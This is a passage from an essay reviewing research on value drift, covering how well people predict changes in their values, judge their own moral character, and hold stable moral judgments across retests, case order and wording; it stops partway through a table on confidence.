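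I think this comparison is less decisive than it looks. Two tests taken ten years apart differ partly because of noise, as in the Dutch surveys. Someone who rates her present and future self in one sitting brings the same mood and reading of the questions to both, so her forecast would look more stable than a real retest even if she had perfect foresight. The researchers also made no such comparison for values. They did ask 7,130 people about matters harder to misremember, such as whether they had the same best friend ten years ago, and found the same gap. This is better evidence that faulty memory doesn't explain the whole gap, but a change of best friend is different from a change in values.

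A forecast of little change may also be reasonable. Suppose a woman thinks her rating of tradition is as likely to rise by two points as to fall by two. Her best single guess is that it will stay where it is, so she predicts the same rating even though she expects it to change. To address a version of this problem, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" and how much they would, and again people reported more past change than they expected in the future. This partly answers the worry, though it is hard to know how much change a given answer represents.

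### Checking forecasts against what happened

A better test is to ask people for a forecast and return years later. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, did this with data from 2,390 Americans who rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 in three surveys, each about nine years apart. In the middle survey, they also predicted how satisfied they would be ten years later. Regardless of direction, 36 per cent predicted too little change, 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent predicted too much. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people did not have the end of history illusion.

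The original researchers analysed the same surveys in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that averages had misled Harris and Busseri, because the averages stayed level while individuals' satisfaction went up and down. They compared this to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height hardly changes although each lift is constantly moving. For individuals, the actual changes were larger than the predicted ones.

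Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that they had also looked at individuals, and that the direction of change matters. People in their sample predicted an average change of 0.82 points, regardless of direction, and experienced 0.97. When direction was included, they had expected about a quarter of a point more improvement than they got. Those in their thirties, forties and fifties were too optimistic, and those over seventy were too pessimistic.

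The two sides' figures are compatible. More people underestimated the amount of change than overestimated it, but the underestimators were a minority, and the average shortfall was about 0.15 on an eleven-point scale. Even that may not be an error, since someone who cannot tell whether her life satisfaction will rise or fall may sensibly guess that it will stay the same. Life satisfaction is also not a value, since a divorce can make someone much less satisfied without changing what she cares about.

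More recent research suggests that people do underestimate how much personality changes. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. They compared the answers with long-running surveys of nearly 167,000 people in four countries. The Americans expected personality traits to change less than almost anything else on the list, but in the surveys those traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more. This result doesn't depend on how well people remember their past selves. But the question was about people in general, and someone who misjudges how much others change could still be right about herself.

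None of these researchers asked people to predict their future values and then measured the same people's values years later. It is plausible that people underestimate how much their values will change, but the evidence for this is indirect.

### Memory and culture

Guo and Spina repeated the comparison for values with students in Britain and Macau. On a nine-point scale, the results were:

| | Average change recalled over 10 years | Average change expected over 10 years |
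|---|---|---|
| British students | 1.61 | 1.09 |
| Chinese students | 1.18 | 1.10 |

The British and Chinese students expected almost exactly the same amount of change, but the British recalled more. This suggests that the gap between recalled and expected change among the British students had more to do with how they saw the past than with a failure to imagine the future. Guo and Spina propose that the past feels closer to Chinese people, who therefore think that less has changed since. When they asked the students directly how much their values had changed and would change, the British again reported more past than future change, and the Chinese did not. This time, however, the Chinese expected more future change than the British did.

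A simpler reason why students might recall more change than they expect is their age. The British students were 22 on average and the Chinese 19, so they were comparing themselves with the children they used to be. A 20-year-old who thinks she changed more between 10 and 20 than she will between 20 and 30 is probably right. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults thought they had become more open to experience over the past ten years but expected no further increase, which matches the usual course of development. Quoidbach and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing forecasts and memories of the same decade of life.

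Haas and Omura's *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (2021) found a larger gap between past and expected change in personality and life satisfaction among Americans than among Japanese people. Their related conference paper, *Understanding Personality and Dynamic Life Stories Through a Cultural Lens*, reports that Japanese people looked back on their lives more favourably than Americans did, and that Americans who judged their past selves harshly tended to have higher self-esteem. People can feel better about themselves by believing they used to be worse, which makes their sense of having improved a poor guide to whether they have.

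### Drift among effective altruists

Savoie's figures concern the narrow kind of drift, in which people become less altruistic. Joey Savoie went through the people he had met in his first year in effective altruism, keeping those who had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months, had acted on it in some way, and were still in touch with him. That left 38 people. He sorted them by how large a part altruism played in their lives, using donations of 50 and 10 per cent as rough markers, and noted where they stood about five years later:

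| Original commitment | People | Still at about that level | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 per cent | 16 | 9 | 7 (44%) |
| About 10 per cent | 22 | 8 | 14 (64%) |
| Both groups | 38 | 17 | 21 (55%) |

Savoie gives the rates as roughly 30 and 60 per cent, but the rates calculated from his counts, shown in the table, are higher. Nobody moved from the lower group to the higher. The more committed people drifted less often, though only three more of them would have drifted if their rate had matched that of the others.

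Savoie talked to many of those who had drifted, and recalls that most had been very confident of staying altruistic. This is the most troubling part of his account, but it rests on conversations rather than forecasts written down beforehand. He doesn't say how confident the seventeen who stayed had been. If they were equally sure, as seems likely, then confidence didn't help predict who would stay.

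The sample is small and informal. Even if Savoie had picked these 38 people at random, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. He suspects that he has understated it, because he tends to lose touch with people who leave the movement. But he chose people who were unusually committed at the time, and a group chosen for scoring high on some measure tends to fall back towards the average. His figures also include both people who stopped caring and people whose new job or city made altruism harder. The figures are compatible with the fairly stable values in the Dutch and German surveys, since a person can do much less for others without ranking helpfulness any lower.

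One of Savoie's readers offered a more hopeful comparison. Of the seventeen people on the 2011 team of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation central to the movement, about three quarters still seemed highly dedicated six and a half years later. Nearly all the rest were four people the reader had marked "unknown", one of whom later came back to work for the organisation. Over the same period another member stopped identifying much with effective altruism. We would expect founders to be unusually committed, but one of them replied that in 2011 they were all students and volunteers, and that five hours a week had been enough to join.

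Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, gathered the available estimates, some of them unpublished, and added a new one for people who had attended a weekend gathering in 2014. He estimated how many people had dropped out of the movement and its work, without trying to settle what value drift means. The additional samples led him to think that highly engaged people drop out less often than earlier figures suggested. Savoie's estimate of "roughly half" is therefore probably too high for the most involved members. But dropping out is an imperfect sign of changed values, because some people leave a movement and keep giving, while others stay mainly because their friends are there.

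Savoie recommends commitment devices. Whether they are wise depends partly on whether the later self would be making a mistake, and people tend to judge this in their own favour.

### Changes that feel like becoming oneself

People who have changed do not always think they have. Wright and colleagues suggest that someone who improves herself may feel that she has uncovered her "true" self and merely stopped doing things that were never like her.

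In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. What counted as good depended on the participants' own values, so people with different values could disagree about who someone really was. If a man leaves a strict church, for example, his secular friends may say that he is finally being himself, while his old congregation says that he has lost his way.

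The participants were judging other people, but if they judge themselves in the same way, almost any change in their values will feel like growth afterward. Alice may say at thirty that the pledge was a phase and that she now knows who she is, but if she had kept it, she might have said that effective altruism showed her who she was. People's feeling that they have become themselves would then be little more than approval of their current values. That feeling might help explain why they expect so little further change, since someone who believes she has found her real self has no obvious reason to keep changing.

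In six studies, Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton found that people tend to think others will come to share their views, whether about politics, science or entertainment (*The Belief in a Favorable Future*, 2017). For example, supporters of a politician expect the politician to become more popular and opponents expect less popular, so at least one side must be wrong. The tendency was strongest when people regarded their view as objectively correct.

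This bears on Goertzel's and Hanson's relaxed attitude to changes in human values. People can easily welcome future generations thinking differently if they imagine those generations correcting other people's mistakes. Someone who expects future generations to agree with her has not yet considered whether she would accept their judgment if they disagreed.

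## How accurately do people judge their own moral character?

Most people think they are morally good, and better than most other people. Psychologists call this tendency to rate oneself above the average person the better-than-average effect, or self-enhancement, which is unrelated to the value of the same name in Schwartz's scheme. People show the effect for many desirable traits, such as intelligence and ambition, but most strongly for moral ones such as honesty. Tappin and McKay (2016) report in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* that people expect their other good qualities to come and go over a lifetime but think they will always have their moral ones.

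If people judged their own character well, value drift would be less worrying, because someone who was becoming less honest or less kind would at least notice. It is hard to establish whether they do, partly because rating oneself above average isn't always a mistake. If a few people lie all the time and everyone else hardly ever does, most people are more honest than the average. People also know much more about themselves than about others, and this alone can lead a reasonable person to rate herself higher.

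### How much of the effect is a mistake

Tappin and McKay tried to estimate how much self-enhancement this difference in knowledge can justify. They asked 270 people recruited online to rate how well each of thirty traits described them, how well it described the average person, and how desirable it was. Ten traits were moral (honest, disloyal), ten concerned competence (hard-working, illogical), and ten concerned sociability (warm, rude). Half the traits in each group were undesirable.

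Suppose a woman rates her own honesty 6 out of 7. Because she knows little about strangers' honesty, she might sensibly guess nearer the middle of the scale and give the average person a 5, without thinking badly of anyone. The more typical she is, the less cautious she needs to be, because her self-ratings are a better guide to other people's. If most people describe themselves much as she does, she has little reason to guess lower for them.

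Tappin and McKay estimated how typical their participants were by comparing each person's self-ratings with the whole group's average self-ratings. For moral traits the coefficient was 0.85. That is, when a participant rated herself one point higher on one moral trait than on another, the group's average self-rating was typically 0.85 points higher too. The coefficient was 0.73 for competence and 0.52 for sociability. They then worked backwards from each person's rating of the average person to the self-rating that would have been justified if uncertainty about others were the only reason for the difference. For moral traits, their formula is:

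justified self-rating = (rating of the average person ÷ 0.85) + 0.61

Reversing their regression exactly requires subtracting 0.61 before dividing. The published formula instead adds it after dividing, which makes every justified moral rating about 1.3 points too high. This doesn't affect their conclusion, because they compared how far apart people placed good and bad traits, and a constant added to every rating cancels out.

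The ratings for "honest" and "insincere" illustrate the method. On average, participants rated themselves 5.93 for honest and 1.80 for insincere, a gap of 4.13 points. They rated the average person 4.44 and 3.32, a gap of 1.12. Dividing 1.12 by 0.85 gives about 1.32, the gap they could have justified in their own ratings. The gap in their self-ratings was thus three points larger than the gap they gave the average person, and uncertainty about strangers accounts for only a fifth of a point of that difference.

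For the full analysis, Tappin and McKay measured how much each rating rose with every extra point of desirability:

| Traits | Rating of self | Rating of average person | Justified rating of self | People above the justified level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 90% |
| Competence | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 81% |
| Sociability | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 50% |

Uncertainty about others explains the whole effect for sociability but almost none of it for morality. On sociability, about as many people fell below the justified level as above it. Participants' self-ratings were most alike on moral traits, so they had the most reason to think others resembled them, but they hardly took this into account. The result for competence was nearly as strong, so morality is less of a special case than the paper's title suggests.

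The method shows that people's ratings of themselves and of others are inconsistent, but not which ratings are wrong. It assumes that the group's self-ratings are accurate on average. If most participants were flattering themselves, their lower opinion of everyone else may have been about right. Tappin and McKay accept that self-ratings may not match behavior. They also note that a low opinion of strangers can be prudent, since trusting a dishonest person may do more harm than doubting an honest one.

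Some of the mismatch probably arises because moral words are vague. Suppose a man thinks fairness means sticking to agreements and his sister thinks it means sharing, and each always does what their own definition requires. Both can truthfully claim to be fairer than most people by that definition. In Tappin and McKay's view, the mistake is not allowing other people to define fairness in their own way too.

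### Prisoners

Prisoners are probably less moral than average, so their self-ratings can help show whether people rate themselves too highly. In *Behind bars but above the bar*, Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014) asked prisoners to compare themselves with other people on traits such as kindness, honesty and morality. The prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the public on every trait except obeying the law, where they rated themselves about average.

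Most prisoners are very unlikely to be more moral than most people outside, so the result counts against the suggestion that people rate themselves highly just because most of them are above average. It is less conclusive about any single trait. A conviction is direct evidence about obeying the law, the trait on which the prisoners rated themselves most modestly. Nobody measured how kind they were, and a man in prison for fraud can still be kinder than his neighbours.

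In a follow-up, *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners*, Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2020) questioned 85 men in two British prisons, most of them convicted of sexual offences, and 67 men from the surrounding area. The prisoners thought that, compared with the average prisoner, they had planned their crimes less, had acted more out of character and were less likely to offend again. Many said they had improved on their own worst trait since the crime, and those who saw more improvement tended to compare themselves more favourably with the public.

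Some of these men may well have changed. But like the students who remembered their earlier selves too harshly, they could believe they had improved even if they hadn't, and they had much more to explain away.

### Whether other people agree

Another way to test self-ratings is to compare them with ratings by informants, such as friends, relatives or colleagues. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) collected self-ratings from 800 people and ratings of them from 958 informants who knew them well. In *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2019) drew attention to a result that they had not emphasised. People's ratings of their own general morality barely correlated with their informants' ratings (0.15 in one sample and 0.10 in the other). For most non-moral traits, including vague ones such as aesthetic sensitivity, the correlations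 were between 0.5 and 0.7.

Helzer, Furr and colleagues, in *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, reached a more encouraging conclusion. They had 173 people rate themselves on 41 statements about fairness, honesty, compassion, temperance, concern to do the right thing and general morality, and obtained ratings of the same people from 493 informants. The correlation for moral character overall was 0.36. The two sets of results compare as follows:

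| What people rated | Sun and Goodwin | Helzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General morality | 0.15 and 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Honesty | 0 to 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Fairness | 0 to 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Compassion | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Temperance | not reported | 0.42 |
| All moral traits combined | not reported | 0.36 |

The samples account for much of the difference. Sun and Goodwin's participants were students, according to Schwitzgebel, whereas more than half of those in the other study were adults from the local community. In that other study, the correlation for overall character was 0.45 among the community adults and 0.23 among the students. For general morality, the estimate for its students was 0.25, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.10 and 0.41. That range includes both of Sun and Goodwin's figures, so the two studies barely conflict about students.

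Students' informants also agreed little with one another. Helzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between two informants rating the same student, compared with 0.36 for the community members. Many of the students' informants were parents or friends from home, who had known them at different ages and may have put bad behaviour down to immaturity. These informants also rated nearly everyone highly. So did Sun and Goodwin's, who gave students an average of about 4.5 out of 5, while the students gave themselves 4.0. When nearly everyone is rated highly, there is little variation for self-ratings to match.

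The results also depend on what the researchers asked. Sun and Goodwin's broadest question was whether someone had a strong moral character and acted morally, and people had to decide for themselves what that meant. A student might have been thinking about her politics while her mother was thinking about whether she phones home. One of Schwitzgebel's readers suggested having both of them rate the same famous person, which would at least show whether one rated more harshly than the other. Helzer and colleagues asked about more specific traits and behaviour, such as telling the truth and rarely overindulging, and combined many answers, which reduces the effect of any one misunderstanding. They found more agreement on statements about behaviour that others could observe and less on statements about especially desirable qualities.

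Agreement was highest for temperance, which is fairly easy to see because friends notice who drinks too much. But some people would say that self-control has little to do with being a good person, and the agreement that Helzer and colleagues found on overall character will impress them less. It is also unclear which moral traits friends judge best, since compassion was among the better ones in Sun and Goodwin's samples but the worst in Helzer and colleagues' study.

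*Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* (Cohen, Panter and colleagues, 2013) found moderately high agreement between people's ratings of themselves and ratings by people who knew them well. The ratings covered two narrower traits, proneness to guilt and "honesty-humility", which combines sincerity and fairness with modesty and a lack of greed. The agreement remained after the researchers accounted for people's tendency to assume that their friends resembled them. Low scores were associated with delinquency and unethical decisions, whether the ratings came from the person or from a friend. People's descriptions of themselves therefore contain some truth, at least for these traits.

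People and their friends can agree and both be wrong. Friends might believe what people say about themselves, or rate the people they like higher on everything. Helzer and colleagues found that agreement hardly changed when they accounted for how much informants liked the person. They also argued that if informants were repeating people's boasts, agreement should be highest on the most desirable qualities, since people would boast about those most, but it was lowest on them. Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, separated the views people shared with their informants from those only one side held. Most of each impression was unique to the person who gave it, and general positivity strongly influenced it. But people who considered themselves moral, and whose informants agreed, were more respected and gave away more money in a laboratory game, so this limited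 agreement seems to reflect something real.

People may not realise how little their view of their own character agrees with their peers' view of it. *Influence of peers' actual appraisals on moral self-representations of Chinese adolescents* asked adolescents how they saw themselves and how they thought their peers saw them, on a questionnaire that covered sympathy and conscientiousness but also traits such as ambition. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.73, while the adolescents' self-ratings and what their peers really thought correlated at 0.24. Someone who imagines what her friends would say about her character may learn little beyond what she already thinks of it.

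### Recorded behaviour

*Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors* (Bollich, 2016) compared students' and their peers' reports of the students' behaviour with audio recordings, which might settle who is right when the two disagree. The 216 students reported how often they did things such as expressing gratitude or sympathy, and up to five peers per student, 982 in all, answered the same questions about them. The students also wore small audio recorders for several days, and trained assistants later listened for the same kinds of behaviour. The students and their peers agreed moderately well, but neither group's reports matched the recordings well.

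This result is striking because the questions were about concrete acts, which left far less room for interpretation than a question about one's moral character. It also shows that agreement between friends doesn't guarantee accuracy. But the recordings were an imperfect standard. A recorder of this type might capture thirty seconds in every ten minutes, or a twentieth of the day. If a student thanks people twenty times a day, it will catch about one of those times, so luck will partly determine which student seems more grateful over a few days. Listeners also often disagree about what counts as sympathy. A poor match could therefore mean that the students were wrong about themselves, or that the recordings were too patchy to show that they were right.

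Research on other traits suggests that patchy recordings are not the whole explanation. In Sun and Vazire's *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, 248 people wore the same kind of recorder for a week and reported on their own personality four times a day. Observers then rated the recordings. Live Science's *People Don't Know When They're Being Jerks* quotes Sun as saying that researchers can trust people's own reports of how outgoing and conscientious they are, but perhaps not of how agreeable they are, which includes kindness and politeness. If the recordings were too crude to test self-knowledge, people should have seemed just as bad at judging how outgoing they were. Still, listeners can more easily tell that someone is talkative than that she is considerate, and they can't recognize a lie unless they already know the truth.

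### Why nobody can measure the error

To measure how wrong people are about their own goodness, a researcher would need to know how good they actually are. In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (2025), Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Jessie Sun imagine a "moralometer", an instrument that could show which of any two people was morally better overall. They conclude that nobody is likely to build one that most theorists would accept.

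One obstacle to measuring this is that someone has to choose the moral standard. If researchers let people rate themselves by their own standards, a campaigner against abortion and a campaigner for abortion rights can each rate themselves highly for conduct that the other condemns, and Adolf Eichmann seems to have thought well of his fellow Nazis' character. If researchers choose the standard instead, and score everyone by, say, their donations, meat-eating and effect on the environment, the scores are only as good as the researchers' moral theory, and ethicists still disagree about which theory is correct.

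Even researchers who agreed on what to include would have to decide how much each item counts. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask whether a stingy person who treats everyone fairly is better than a generous one who plays favourites, and there may be no exact answer. They think some comparisons are still clear, since Stalin was worse than Martin Luther King, whatever virtues Stalin had. But most people are much closer together morally than that, and someone wondering whether her values have drifted is comparing two versions of herself, who are probably closer still.

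Moral character is also hard to measure in practice. People can know their own motives in a way that others can't, but they have reasons to think well of themselves and to hide what they know. Job applicants describe themselves as considerably more sincere and fair than people do when nothing is at stake. The ideal informant would know a person well without particularly liking them, but most people know few informants like that. Researchers can easily observe whether someone cheats in a game for small stakes, but this may be a poor guide to how she treats her family. More revealing acts, such as donating a kidney or betraying a spouse, are rare or hidden. People can also do the same thing for different reasons. In one study, 47 per cent of online workers said financial need was their main reason for keeping a bonus they could have donated.

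Random errors of this sort would only make self-ratings less informative. Sun and Schwitzgebel also describe a more troubling possibility, that better people rate themselves lower than worse people do. A good person may be more willing to admit her faults, or too modest to give herself top marks. A man who knows a lot about sexism may see traces of it in himself, while a more sexist man who has never thought about it sees none. And people with demanding standards fall short of them more often than people who aim only for mediocrity.

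Someone whose moral standards fall could rate herself more highly while behaving worse. Suppose that Alice, at nineteen, had given eight per cent of her income while believing that she owed ten. She would have rated herself as failing. At thirty she gives a little over one per cent, thinks that one per cent is generous, and rates herself a success. Anyone who relied on her self-ratings, including Alice, would wrongly conclude that she had improved, when her giving had fallen by more than four fifths.

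Sun and Schwitzgebel offer these inversions as speculation, though the evidence from prisoners gives them some support. The inversions can't hold for every trait, because people who scored themselves low on honesty-humility and guilt did behave worse. They seem most likely when the question is broad and people set their own standard, as when they ask themselves whether they are good.

A high opinion of one's own character is therefore weak evidence of good character, but nobody can say exactly how weak. Self-ratings correlate only weakly with informants' ratings and match the recordings poorly, but this doesn't prove that people are badly wrong about themselves, because the informants may be wrong and the recorders may have missed what matters. Concluding that most people are worse than they think would be just as hasty, and in Sun and Goodwin's samples the informants thought better of people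 than those people thought of themselves.

Narrower questions about moral character are easier to answer. Sun and Schwitzgebel recommend studying particular virtues, behaviours or settings, although they warn that honesty and compassion are also difficult to measure. Alice can check her giving against her bank statements, but she has no similar way to check whether she is a worse person than she was in college.

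### Little wish to be better

People could make up for poor self-knowledge by trying to become more moral anyway, but few make this a priority. Sun and Goodwin asked participants how much they wanted to change each of their traits. People wanted to change moral traits such as honesty and fairness less than traits such as anxiety and productiveness, even after the researchers accounted for how highly they already rated themselves. Participants also picked their three most important goals. *When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020) reports that in one sample, 48 per cent chose becoming less anxious, 44 per cent becoming less depressed, 9 per cent becoming more compassionate, and 3 per cent becoming more moral in general.

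Schwitzgebel takes this as support for his view that most people aim to be morally mediocre. Those who rated themselves highest gave moral improvement even lower priority, perhaps because they thought they were already good enough. But the figures don't show that people are indifferent to morality. A student who can barely get out of bed has good reason to put depression first, and someone who wants to be less angry may want this for her family's sake. The informants had similar priorities for their friends, and they too seemed to choose the changes that would make the person happier.

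A later paper, *What’s in It for Me?* (2025), also attributes the low priority people give to moral improvement to their belief that it would be worse for their well-being than other changes. Still, in a survey described in WashU's *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, many people thought that becoming more moral would make them happier, and nearly half said they wanted it mainly for their own sake. They may expect to gain more from other changes, such as becoming less anxious.

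Sun and Goodwin also found that people generally wanted to improve most on the traits where they rated themselves lowest, but that this pattern was weaker for moral traits. They compared traits at one point in time, so their results can't show how people respond when they get worse. But the results do suggest that noticing a moral decline may not be enough to make someone try to reverse it. A man who realises that he has become less honest may decide that he is still honest enough, though he might well try to do something about becoming less sociable.

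## How reliable are moral judgments, and does confidence show which are right?

Someone who misjudges her own character may still have sound views about right and wrong. There is no agreed list of correct answers to check those views against, but some mistakes can be found without one. Suppose a man says on Monday that a doctor should lie to a dying patient, and on Friday that she should not. If he has learned nothing new about the case, he was wrong at least once. He must also be wrong sometimes if his verdict depends on something he himself considers irrelevant, such as which of two cases he heard first.

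An anti-realist can accept this reasoning too, because if the man's verdicts are meant to express what he values, at least one of them expresses it badly.

### The same dilemma a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by causing one death. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with 4 meaning neither. Six to eight days later they answered again. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time so that people would be less likely to remember the stories.

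| Dilemma | Correlation between the two answers | Rating changed | Rating crossed to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

The correlations are a poor measure of how often people changed their minds. Transplant has one of the lowest correlations, yet people changed their answers to it least. This is probably because most people gave similar answers to Transplant, and correlations tend to be low when answers differ little from person to person.

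Many of the changes were only of degree, such as from 6 to 7. The 14 per cent that crossed the midpoint are more serious. They moved by 3.6 points on average, so most were not small shifts between 3 and 5. At least one of the two answers in each reversal was wrong, so at least 7 per cent of all the answers must have been wrong. The true figure could be far higher, because people can also give the same wrong answer twice.

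About 46 per cent of people never reversed a judgment, 33 per cent reversed one of the six, and 21 per cent reversed two or more, so a few careless participants can't account for the reversals.

Changing a moral judgment is not a fault if the person has found a reason to. To see whether people had, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited participants back for a third round about a week later, and 241 gave usable answers. Almost half said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone since the study began, but only 16 per cent said this had changed their mind about any of them. Those people accounted for just 19 per cent of the reversals between the first two rounds. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness hardly predicted who would change their judgments.

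The researchers also expected a change made for a reason to last, but people who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they lacked reasons, because most of the earlier reversals could still have lasted. Only 12 per cent of answers crossed the midpoint between the second and third rounds, so even with odds five times as high, only about a third of the earlier reversals would have been followed by another. The best evidence that people lacked reasons is that so few reported any, though people do not always know why they changed their minds.

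Some of the instability may come from the setting. People paid a dollar to answer questions about sharks and runaway vehicles may think less carefully than they would about a decision of their own, and dilemmas of this kind are also meant to be difficult. But answers to them don't seem to be unusually unstable. On a widely used questionnaire about general moral principles, the correlations between earlier and later answers have ranged from 0.46 to 0.82.

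People's values can hardly drift far in a week, yet in these results one answer in seven changed sides. So if a woman now disagrees with something she wrote about a hard case five years ago, that is only weak evidence that her values have drifted. She would have better evidence if her judgments about many cases had moved in the same direction.

### Order and wording

Philosophers have long argued about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone intervenes. Most people find it more acceptable to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, than to push someone into its path. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which people read such cases affected their answers, even when those people were professional philosophers.

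They then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged a case called Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar, and one other case. In Push, someone shoves a hiker in front of the boxcar, and in Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person in front of it. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad):

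| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

On average, people rated diverting the boxcar as slightly good if they read about it first and slightly bad if they had just read about one of the other cases. Order also affected whether they saw a moral difference between cases. Of those who read Switch first, 24 per cent gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45 per cent of those who read Push first.

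The order of the cases affected the 77 per cent of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem about as much as it affected the others. These philosophers had little left to learn from the first case, so learning probably doesn't explain the effect on them. It may give other people a good reason to judge the second case differently, since someone who has just imagined pushing a hiker to his death may notice that diverting the boxcar kills a person too. Order also affected specialists in ethics. When Switch came first, 26 per cent of them rated their two cases the same, compared with 56 per cent when it came second.

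Asking people to reflect didn't help either. Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They typically spent about a minute and a half on the first case, twice as long as the other participants, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much. The experiment didn't test the effect of much longer reflection, such as a month of thought.

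Wording had an even larger effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman described a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Across this story and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the description gave the number who would be saved, and 79 per cent chose it when the description gave the number who would die. The figures for the other academics were 43 and 83 per cent.

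The psychologist David Mandel has suggested, more charitably, that people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "600 will die" to mean at least 600, in which case their choices would make sense. But if that were the whole explanation, the same wording should have had the same effect in the second story people read. Instead, their answers to the second story moved closer to the ones they had just given.

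In the 2012 study, the order of the cases affected both philosophers' verdicts and the principles they endorsed afterwards. The larger study did not replicate the effect on principles, which had been one of the more worrying findings. Whichever case they had read first, about 60 per cent of philosophers in the larger study endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect.

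Philosophers may also resist some effects of wording. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five effects. In one story, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned the five who would be saved than when it mentioned the fisherman who would be killed, but the wording had no clear effect on philosophers. Wording swayed both groups on choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, like those about the disease. The evidence that philosophers have an advantage is thin, since the difference between the groups over all five stories was not statistically significant, and one of the researchers conceded that the laypeople's result for the shark story would not be significant after correcting for multiple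 tests.

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of the experiments, concludes that order effects are probably real, though inflated by selective publication, and that they mostly concern cases where people feel torn. Reading a particular story first doesn't lead anyone to approve of murder for fun, for example. The review also suggests that order makes people stricter but not more lenient. The averages for the boxcar cases fit this only roughly, since reading Switch first made people a little more lenient about Push and Drop.

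This is some comfort about cruelty and slavery, but less about the changes that worry people in their own lives. Thoughtful people feel torn about how much someone like Alice owes to strangers and how much to a family of her own. Her answers may well depend on whether she has just read about a famine or just paid for a child's shoes.

### Disgust

The most memorable experiments on irrelevant influences concern disgust, and they have held up worst. In one, researchers hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "often", then told them about Dan, a student representative who often picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. About a third judged that Dan had done something wrong, and one explained that "it just seems like he's up to something." In other experiments, people smelled a foul spray, watched an unpleasant film clip or washed their hands before making moral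 judgments.

Many of these experiments had only twenty or thirty people in each group, and several direct replications failed. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* plots each reported effect size against sample size and finds a lopsided pattern, of the kind that appears when small studies are published only if their results are striking. Across fifty published and unpublished experiments, the average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and correcting for publication bias reduced it to roughly zero.

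Whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher is not completely settled. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, pooled the experiments again and reported support for the idea. They also found that immoral acts disgust people, with a moderate effect of 0.55 standard deviations, but this is a separate claim and isn't evidence of error in moral judgment. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, used data on more than 72,000 people and found that those who are easily disgusted tend to condemn more, with a correlation of 0.23. This isn't evidence of error either, because it concerns a lasting difference between people and doesn't show that a bad smell can change anyone's verdict. At present, disgust is a poor reason to distrust moral judgments, and the results on retesting, order and wording are much better reasons.

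### What confidence tracks

Confidence can help people tell which of their moral judgments are reliable only if confident judgments are right more often than hesitant ones. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, and psychologists measure it with questions that have known answers. They can't do this for moral judgments, but they can study what tends to accompany confidence in them.

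One thing it goes along with is strong agreement or disagreement. Heinzelmann and Tran, in *Extremists are more confident*, report five studies, mostly about the ethics of genetic technology, in which they compared how far people's answers lay from the middle of the scale with how sure people were:

| Participants | What they judged | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
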